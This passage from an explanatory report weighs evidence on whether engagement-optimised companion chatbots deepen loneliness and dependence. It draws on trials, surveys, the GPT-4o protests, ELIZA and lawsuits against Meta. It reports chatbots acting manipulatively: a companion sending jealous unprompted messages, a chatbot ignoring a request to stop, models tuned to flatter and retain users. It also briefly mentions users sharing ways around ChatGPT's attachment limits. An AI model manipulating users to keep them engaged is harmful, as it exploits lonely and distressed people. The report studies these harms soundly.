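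Meta's chatbots could message users first, referring to earlier conversations or asking about a topic the user had discussed, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation, and only if the user had written to it at least five times. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. A Meta spokesperson said the feature would let people continue exploring topics that interested them. The company wouldn't say whether the chatbots would carry advertising.

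Here the behaviour was built into the product, and retention was one of the stated reasons. The reports don't include a figure for how many more people came back as a result. The limits would make the behaviour less intrusive than many apps' notifications, which keep coming however often people ignore them.

Unprompted messages from companions can be much more personal. A Character.AI user in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her companion sent messages to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" The app's makers must have built the notification feature, but the jealousy could have come from the character's description, from training or from fiction.

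Unprompted messages are spreading to assistants that do tasks for people. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that, according to *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Two months later, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) described a staff member's complaint that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She objected on privacy grounds. The reminder directed her to her sister and away from Meta's product, so unprompted messages aren't always attempts to win more of someone's time.

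### What devoted users' accounts can show

Much of this evidence comes from people who are unusually attached to chatbots or worried about them. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and wrote directly to some people who had already posted about their relationships. Sixteen people recruited this way can describe how a behaviour felt, but their accounts can't show how common it is. They also chose which chat excerpts to share. The paper's conclusion that companions are "designed to hold on tightly" goes further than its evidence, since the researchers studied conversations, not how companies made the chatbots.

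Samples from forums are larger but have a similar problem. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts and ended with 3,930. Their search scored posts higher if they combined words about attachment with words about distress, so the final set was bound to contain many posts about distressed attachment. They also used a language model to guess which authors were teenagers. The posts are still useful evidence about guilt, because many users felt guilty or obliged to the chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. De Freitas and colleagues found no effect of guilt after a 15-minute chat, but both results make sense if guilt takes time to develop.

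Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. They identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot for company, and going down a "rabbit hole" of questions. Only the second depends mainly on a relationship with the chatbot. The researchers trace all three to how easily users get exactly what they want, which they compare to having a genie. If they are right, a chatbot could be hard to leave even if it never flatters users or pleads with them to stay.

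Records of whole conversations avoid some of these problems. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. Signs of excessive emotional reliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort, appeared at least once in 63.2% of the 114 chat histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The first figure is higher partly because a history with hundreds of messages has many chances to include one sign. The researchers found visible evidence of harm in 10.5% of the histories.

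The donors were also self-selected. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats, and people may have held back the most embarrassing ones. Some harms, such as neglecting a friend or losing a night's sleep, might never come up in the chats.

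## Does AI companionship relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Survey estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for company range from 4% to about 75%, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as such use.

### How many people use chatbots for company

In a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at some point in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of the 33% used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and just 5% used a product designed for companionship.

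American figures are similar for adults and much higher for teenagers. Among adult internet users, 27% have some significant emotional or social involvement with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). A 2025 survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. The three-quarters figure includes anyone who tried a character once out of curiosity.

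Other surveys measure how many people ask AI for help. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have asked it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. That figure would include someone who wants a breathing exercise before a job interview but may not want company.

Company data seem to conflict with these surveys partly because the surveys count people, while the company data count messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Suppose 100 people each send ChatGPT 100 messages a week, and 33 of them send six messages about their relationships. A third of the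 users have confided in the chatbot, but only about 2% of the messages are about relationships. The ChatGPT data also leave out companion apps.

Even on a companion app, estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend on how it is measured. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 11.8% of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot. Among those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, though some of these were role-play.

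### Relief within minutes

De Freitas and his two co-authors on the study of manipulative farewells also worked with Stefano Puntoni to test whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they report that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The chatbot kept providing relief over a week of use, and it helped most when people felt heard. Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, cites the comparison with human conversation as a reason to consider AI companions as a response to widespread loneliness.

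These experiments are convincing about how people feel just after a conversation. But a brief chat with someone chosen by an experimenter is a low standard for human company, and people who feel better right after a chat may be as lonely as ever a few days later.

Users also often describe AI companionship positively. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, and it probably missed students who had stopped using Replika because they got nothing from it.

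The benefit is harder to find after a few weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

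### The OpenAI–MIT trial

In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers didn't control how much people used the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonelier, though news reports often summarise it that way.

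The researchers randomly assigned people to type to a chatbot, talk to one with a neutral voice or talk to one with a more expressive voice. They also assigned them to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Voice seemed better than text at first for both loneliness and emotional dependence, but its advantage shrank among heavy users. People who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot.

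In every group, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and socialised less with other people. This is a correlation. The extra use may have caused the loneliness, or a bad month may have made some participants both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, discusses the trial alongside a survey of roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users from the same report. The survey covers many more people, but it can't make up for the trial's lack of a comparison group.

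### Warmer and colder versions of the same chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested a feature that engagement optimisation might plausibly produce. They made several versions of one chatbot that differed in how hard it tried to form a relationship, using a technique called a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that represents a trait, which researchers add to the model's internal calculations while it writes:

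steered state = original state + λ × vector

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed in their value of λ. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, spoke of its emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and confided in the user. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics.

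The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
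| Wanting AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after four weeks | No detectable difference |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots less as the weeks passed, and gradually came to enjoy the cold ones more. The warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation than the cold ones did, but this benefit also shrank. Yet people who had talked to the warm chatbots were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion later. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also study in addiction.

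As the first two rows of the table show, a company that tested the versions in a single conversation would greatly overestimate how much more engaging people would find the warm one after a month. But the appeal of warmth didn't disappear, and it was strongest at a moderate level, around λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so a company that wanted a more engaging chatbot would still have had a reason to make it warmer.

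The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of dependency. If the two trends were coin tosses, a quarter of participants would land in this group, so the 23% alone is weak evidence of dependency. The differences between versions are more informative. About four more people in every 100 showed the pattern with relationship-seeking versions, and about nine more when they also discussed emotional subjects. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access.

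Talking to the chatbot about feelings for a month didn't improve people's emotional health. They ended up very slightly worse off than people who talked to it about politics, with a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Another group had only one conversation with the chatbot, at the start of the month. Compared with that group, the people who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed emotions had not changed. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but took up time that people could have used in a more helpful way. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

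The trial also tested the effect of the chatbot's memory, which many users say makes a companion feel real. Participants noticed when the chatbot could remember earlier chats, and saw it as slightly more of a friend. But memory had little effect on most other outcomes. Participants still found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary adults who used an assigned chatbot on a fixed schedule. Character.AI's users reportedly averaged about two hours a day with characters they had chosen. Researchers can see how an attachment begins in four weeks of short conversations, but a much longer or more intense relationship might turn out better or worse.

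### Two weeks without AI

The main 2026 trial instead took chatbots away. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, a small effect, enough to move an average person past about four in every 100 others. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16, although only 442 people answered that survey. The group that stopped also met more people face to face and felt more supported. Their general wellbeing and emotional state didn't change significantly.

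Few participants had been using AI as a companion. More than four-fifths said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how the two weeks had affected their social lives, about 8% said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet may end up going to lunch with them. Other participants mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

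If Zhao and colleagues are right, a chatbot can make people lonelier just by being useful, even if it never flatters them or pretends to love them. That would be a problem for critics who attribute the harm mainly to artificial intimacy, because a company could remove every needy message from its product and still leave its users with fewer reasons to talk to one another.

The result needs replicating because participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others. Giving the control group a day off was meant to reduce this problem, but can't have removed it. The trial also provides little evidence about people who rely on a companion for most of their conversation. They might meet more people without it, or just lose the company.

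### What companion users report

The trials provide little evidence about people who choose a companion app for themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, covers such people, but it is observational. Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 Character.AI users about life satisfaction, moods, loneliness, support and belonging, and combined the answers into a single wellbeing score.

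Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing on average. But among people with similar intensity of use, those who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing. This was true whether the researchers identified companionship from people's main reason for using chatbots, their descriptions of the relationship or their chats. The link between intensity and higher wellbeing did not appear in the analysis of chats.

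The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who confided more in their chatbots. In human friendships, confiding usually goes with feeling better. The result held only when the researchers identified companionship by people's main reason for using chatbots, a group of about 133 participants. An alternative explanation is that people in trouble have more to confide. Most of the highly revealing conversations involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

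People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. If chatbots made up for missing friends, a small social circle should matter less to the people who used them this way. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, and their tests suggest any such effect is small.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the paper does. The paper's survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that companions made users worse off. It also found no evidence that the link between AI companionship and low wellbeing was stronger for people with few close ties.

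For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang's team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 replied. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start usually still did, and those who used them intensively at the follow-up had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. The researchers conclude that chatbots may reduce wellbeing by displacing human company.

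Their data fit the idea that chatbot use reduces time with friends, but they also fit the idea that people use chatbots more when they see less of their friends. The team measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the data can't show which changed first. Someone who turned to a chatbot after their friends moved away could have given the same answers as someone who saw less of their friends because of the chatbot. After the researchers controlled for wellbeing at the start and later chatbot use, heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The indirect link through continued use was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

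*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users' posts before and after they began discussing AI companions, with similar users who did not as a comparison group. The effects were mixed, and included more language about loneliness. People may have become lonelier, or they may have found a community where they could say they were lonely.

### How all these results can be true

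Part of the disagreement comes from measuring loneliness over different periods. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later. De Freitas and colleagues measured short-term relief, while the month-long trials mostly measured longer-term change. Someone could also feel less lonely each evening but become slightly lonelier over a year, if the relief made it easier to put off calling a friend.

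Averages can also hide harm. If 95 people in a trial each become one point less lonely and five each become 19 points lonelier, the average doesn't change. Those five may be the people who most need protection, and people like them are probably more common among real users than in trials. According to Gawel, almost half of generative AI users in severe psychological distress turn to it for help with their mental health, compared with nearly a third of all users.

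Another problem with surveys is that lonely people have more reason to use a companion in the first place, so users can look lonelier than non-users even if companions help. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely and score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others start using a companion chatbot, which lowers each user's score by 5 points. A survey would then find an average score of about 42 among users and 34 among non-users.

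| Group | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, use a companion | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Lonely, don't use one | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not lonely, use a companion | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| Not lonely, don't use one | 720 | 30 | 30 |

After the change, users have an average loneliness score of 42 and non-users 34. A survey would find users 8 points lonelier, even though the chatbot helped all of them. If it had instead made every user 5 points lonelier, the gap would be 18 points. Users would be lonelier than non-users in both cases, so the direction of the correlation is almost no help in determining the chatbot's effect.

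Measuring loneliness beforehand helps researchers compare people who started out equally lonely. But if one of two people with equal scores in January goes through a divorce in March, the divorce may both make that person lonelier and lead them to download a companion app. Only random assignment reliably deals with this problem, and no published trial seems to have randomly assigned lonely people to a commercial companion app for a year.

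The trials so far suggest that, for most people, a few minutes a day with an AI companion has little or no lasting effect on loneliness. They provide much less evidence about heavy users and people in distress, the groups for whom the surveys give most cause for concern.

### Is it attachment, or addiction?

Researchers often call strong ties to chatbots "attachment" and heavy use "addiction". Dolan describes a critical review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies did not establish either.

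In psychology, as Dolan explains, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to when distressed, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when apart. A teenager might enjoy talking to a vampire on Character.AI every night without being attached to it in any of these ways. Frequent use counts as addiction only if the person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite the harm it does.

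The review has its own weaknesses. The records of its original literature search were lost, so the researchers had to reconstruct their set of studies, which they acknowledge is incomplete. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. Failing to show attachment also does not rule it out, particularly if the studies never measured most of its components.

The evidence is better for some parts of attachment than for others. Kirk and colleagues' main measure was sadness at the end of conversations, which corresponds to missing someone. They also found that people who discussed their feelings relied on the chatbot more, for example by wanting to take their problems to it between sessions, which is close to seeking comfort when distressed. They did not test whether the chatbot gave anyone the confidence to explore the world.

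Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve after an update changes their companion's personality. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they might not justify a diagnosis. People also grieve when they lose someone they love, though, and that isn't usually called withdrawal. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users, in which disruptions from updates and faults damaged people's trust so badly that they gave up the relationship. Someone with an addiction would probably find it much harder to leave.

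Other evidence for addiction comes mostly from people who already think they have a problem or who belong to groups devoted to companions. The Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues analysed are good reason to believe that some people lose control, but they can't be used to estimate how many. A survey of 123 Replika users, recruited from social media groups for companion users, found more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms, among those who rated their relationship with Replika more highly.

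Most users probably don't get hooked on AI companions. In the 21-day trial, researchers who followed up four weeks later found that word games were more habit-forming than the companion. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI within about a year. Those who had originally used chatbots mainly for companionship were no more likely than the others to have continued. Intensive users were more likely to continue, but the measure of intensity included emotional connection as well as time, so attachment may still help keep people on the app.

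## Would these effects arise without the incentive?

People confided in a chatbot in the 1960s, when nobody stood to earn anything from it. Whether that counts against critics of engagement optimisation depends on which of three claims they make.

| Claim about the incentive | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary | Without it, the effect doesn't happen | A clear case of the effect without the incentive |
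| It is sufficient | Wherever it exists, the effect follows | A clear case of the incentive without the effect |
| It contributes | It makes the effect stronger or more common | Evidence that the effect is just as strong without it, other things being equal |

A cause can contribute to an effect without being necessary or sufficient for it. Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, even though some people who never smoke get the disease and most smokers don't. One good counterexample can refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, but testing whether it contributes requires comparing cases with and without it.

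### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, partly with research money from the US Department of Defense. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to it. One rule could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. The best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. If a therapist responds to a story about a boat trip by asking about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so read most of the meaning into its replies themselves.

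*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) recounts how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum, other users told ELIZA about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt close to it after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing.

This evidence is anecdotal. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine they had a problem and were discussing it with a psychiatrist, so some confided because he had asked them to. Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, considered whether the secretary might be fictional or a composite, though they later became fairly sure they had identified her. The accounts also describe short sessions and don't establish whether anyone came to depend on ELIZA or saw less of their friends.

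ELIZA therefore shows that people can confide in a machine without a commercial incentive behind it, but not that lasting dependence can arise without one. ELIZA's design was also not entirely neutral, since Weizenbaum wrote that one of DOCTOR's main aims was "to keep the conversation going", even if that meant hiding its misunderstandings. The program knew almost nothing about the world, and asking questions made that harder to notice. Weizenbaum had no usage figures to raise, but a company that trains a chatbot to get replies, as Chai did, could arrive at the same technique for that purpose.

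### Relationships that began by accident

Some people in relationships with chatbots say they weren't looking for one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. In 10.2% of the posts, people described a relationship that had begun unintentionally, mostly while using a chatbot for practical tasks. Only 6.5% described a deliberate start. ChatGPT was the most common partner, mentioned in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

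These figures call for some caution because five posts in six gave no information about how the relationship began, and agreement between the two language models used to classify the posts was only moderate. Replika users have their own forum, so they may be underrepresented here. Members introducing their partners also tend to stress that they are not lonely and never sought an AI companion, which may be true but is also less embarrassing to say. Even posts on forums devoted to companions are an uncertain guide to relationships. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) found that only 45% of 5,504 posts from eight such forums concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, although the search had favoured words about attachment.

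Still, the posts are enough to show that people can fall in love with a product nobody sold them as a companion. They don't show that this happens without the incentive, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on which replies users preferred, and that training may have contributed even to relationships the users never intended. Demand alone doesn't easily explain these relationships either, since these users hadn't gone looking for company.

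Users' own effort is better evidence of demand. Forum members advise one another to tell the chatbot when it sounds too sterile and to praise it when it gets the tone right. Some save a description of their companion's style, its "voice DNA", and paste it back in when the personality drifts. Others share instructions for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions on emotional attachment. These users are making the chatbot more intimate themselves, sometimes against the company's wishes, and would probably get some of what they want from a model with no engagement training.

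### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

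Many users also resented having the decision made for them. Lai concludes that this loss of choice was a key catalyst in turning individual complaints into a protest about rights. But the data can show only that the two kinds of complaint tended to occur together, which is unsurprising since both are about choice.

The protests reached their peak when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories:

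| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of conversation or quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but most of these posts didn't mention it. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so they represent a vocal minority. But the often-quoted figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day may understate its appeal, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

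The protests don't show whether the incentive was to blame. People often object when a company takes away something they like, and social media users have protested against unwelcome changes for years. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Protests would be expected in either case, so researchers would need to know how people would have reacted to losing an equally capable model that OpenAI had not trained on users' preferences.

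The episode is more useful as evidence against the claim that the incentive is sufficient to produce these effects. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its most devoted users, yet it withdrew the model they were devoted to. Wu notes that it also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. But OpenAI may have misjudged how users would react, and it quickly reversed the decision when they complained, so the withdrawal doesn't prove restraint.

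### Unmet need for care and company

Another explanation is that people turn to chatbots because they can't get help or company elsewhere. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who already used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks.

Cost was a common reason. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had lost both their therapist and their friends when they moved for work or study. A remote worker with few outside contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Even people with friends often didn't want to burden them with the same problems again. Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects, often without noticing.

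These accounts make it very plausible that people would want a sympathetic chatbot whatever its maker's motives. But demand and design can multiply each other's effects. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them are lonely. With a plain chatbot, 10% of the lonely users and 1% of the others become dependent. With a chatbot tuned for engagement, the figures are 30% and 2%. The table shows how many people become dependent with each chatbot, and how many would if nobody were lonely.

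| Chatbot | 100 of 1,000 users lonely | No users lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19 | 10 |
| Tuned for engagement | 48 | 20 |

In this hypothetical example, ending loneliness would prevent 28 of the 48 cases, or 58%. Replacing the tuned chatbot with a plain one would prevent 29, or 60%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many cases require both loneliness and tuning. So even if loneliness accounts for over half of all dependence, the incentive could also account for over half.

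The month-long British trial found that warmer chatbots left people wanting AI companionship more, which is evidence that design matters. But the trial did not compare business models, so it supports the claim that the incentive contributes to these effects only if the incentive leads companies to make their chatbots warmer.

Vecchione and colleagues go further and describe the assistants as optimised to deepen engagement. Their participants often thought so too, and one compared the questions at the end of every chat to social media techniques. But users can't see how a company trained its chatbot, so their accounts are much better evidence of why they needed support than of why the chatbot behaved as it did.

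### A social network of simulated users

The equivalent argument about feeds is that some of social media's faults come from how people share and follow, whatever the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by simulating a network of 500 users, all played by a language model. They took each user's age, income, religion, party and other details from a respondent to an American election survey, and had the model add an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something from a feed of ten posts, or follow someone.

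The users soon separated by party. The researchers measured this with an index:

E–I index = (follows across groups − follows within groups) ÷ all follows

The average over five runs was −0.84, meaning about 92% of follows were within the same political group. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was almost zero in one run.

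Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their standard simulation doesn't quite support that, because half of each feed consisted of heavily reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. They also ran a better test, in which those posts appeared newest first.

| Outcome | Popular posts favoured | Newest posts first |
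|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Separation by party | Strong | Not reduced |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

In the simulation, engagement ranking contributed heavily to inequality but wasn't necessary for political separation or for the influence of partisan users. The researchers attribute this to reposts, which introduce users to new accounts that they then follow and see more often. If people mostly repost what provokes them, the network grows around provocative accounts even without ranking.

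The simulation's main weakness is that its users were language models. A model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans because it is imitating a stereotype. It also probably learned how people behave online partly from posts on platforms that rank by engagement, so removing the ranking from the simulation may not remove the ranking's influence on the model. The standard version of the simulation gave similar results with two other language models, but they could share these biases. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point.

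*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a newer simulation study partly by researchers at Meta, showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. Adding verified news to their feeds changed their behaviour in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, which offers some reassurance about the method. Moving news higher up the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, so the order of posts seems to matter a good deal, at least to simulated users.

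Neither simulation measured anyone's ability to concentrate. Larooij and Törnberg measured polarisation and how attention was divided among accounts. A network could divide attention equally among accounts and still interrupt each user every two minutes.

The closest evidence on individual use comes from the experiment during the 2020 US election, in which most of the participants' use continued after they were switched to a chronological feed. Some of that use may have depended on notifications and infinite scroll, and some on wanting to know what friends were doing.

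### Can a company exploit a tendency it didn't create?

Critics can accept that people readily confide in machines and still blame a company for taking advantage of it, because the company decides how much its product encourages them to confide. Vecchione and colleagues argue that it matters less whether a company intended its chatbot to flatter people than whether it could foresee the effects, treated them as a safety problem and put users' safety ahead of engagement.

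The tendency has been foreseeable since ELIZA. In 1967, Weizenbaum decided that the program had to reveal its misunderstandings instead of hiding them. He gave a newer version a script that asked the user to confirm its assumptions, such as whether a ball was a circle or a sphere. Using this version was far less like talking to a therapist. Weizenbaum had no revenue to lose, but a company that made its chatbot less absorbing might lose some.

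A company that foresees a harm is responsible for it, but its foresight doesn't show that the profit motive caused the harm. A charity that gave away a chatbot and ignored signs that users were becoming dependent on it would deserve much the same criticism. To blame the profit motive in particular, critics need evidence that a company did more to increase engagement than it would have done without that motive.

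Another possibility is that adults value what critics call dependence. In the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues classified, 25.4% described a clear overall benefit from the relationship and only 3.0% a clear overall harm, although 9.5% mentioned emotional dependence or addiction. One member with borderline personality disorder, who found talking to people exhausting, said that chatbot conversations left more energy for human friends. Another had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to a companion on GPT-4o. An outsider might call that dependence, but few would say the same of someone who works long hours to visit a partner abroad.

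The forum is a poor place to count harms because it welcomes positive accounts and people who regret a relationship have little reason to stay. But its members' reasons deserve to be taken seriously. Some of the GPT-4o protesters compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who claims to know what a child wants. OpenAI (2026) itself endorsed "treating adults like adults" when it announced the model's retirement, though this principle also suits a company that sells subscriptions.

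The experiments with time limits showed that people's approval of their own habits is not always decisive. It can also reflect a lack of alternatives. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants wished she had a person to talk to instead of a chatbot, but taking the chatbot away would not have given her one. Respect for adults' choices is a good argument for letting her keep it, but it doesn't justify everything the product does. For example, another participant told a chatbot to stop asking questions because the conversation was over, and it still sent the last message.

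## What have company documents and court cases shown?

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what their staff aimed for and knew. In 2026 American courts began to rule on whether social media companies had harmed young users. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them undecided. A verdict decides them, though an appeal court can overturn it.

### Suing over design instead of posts

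Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. For example, if a teenager becomes ill after watching videos that promote extreme dieting, her parents usually can't sue the platform for publishing them. Social media companies have also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as a defence.

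Plaintiffs have therefore focused on the companies' own decisions. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people scrolling, whatever the posts contained (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). They also accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to this second claim because it concerns Meta's own statements.

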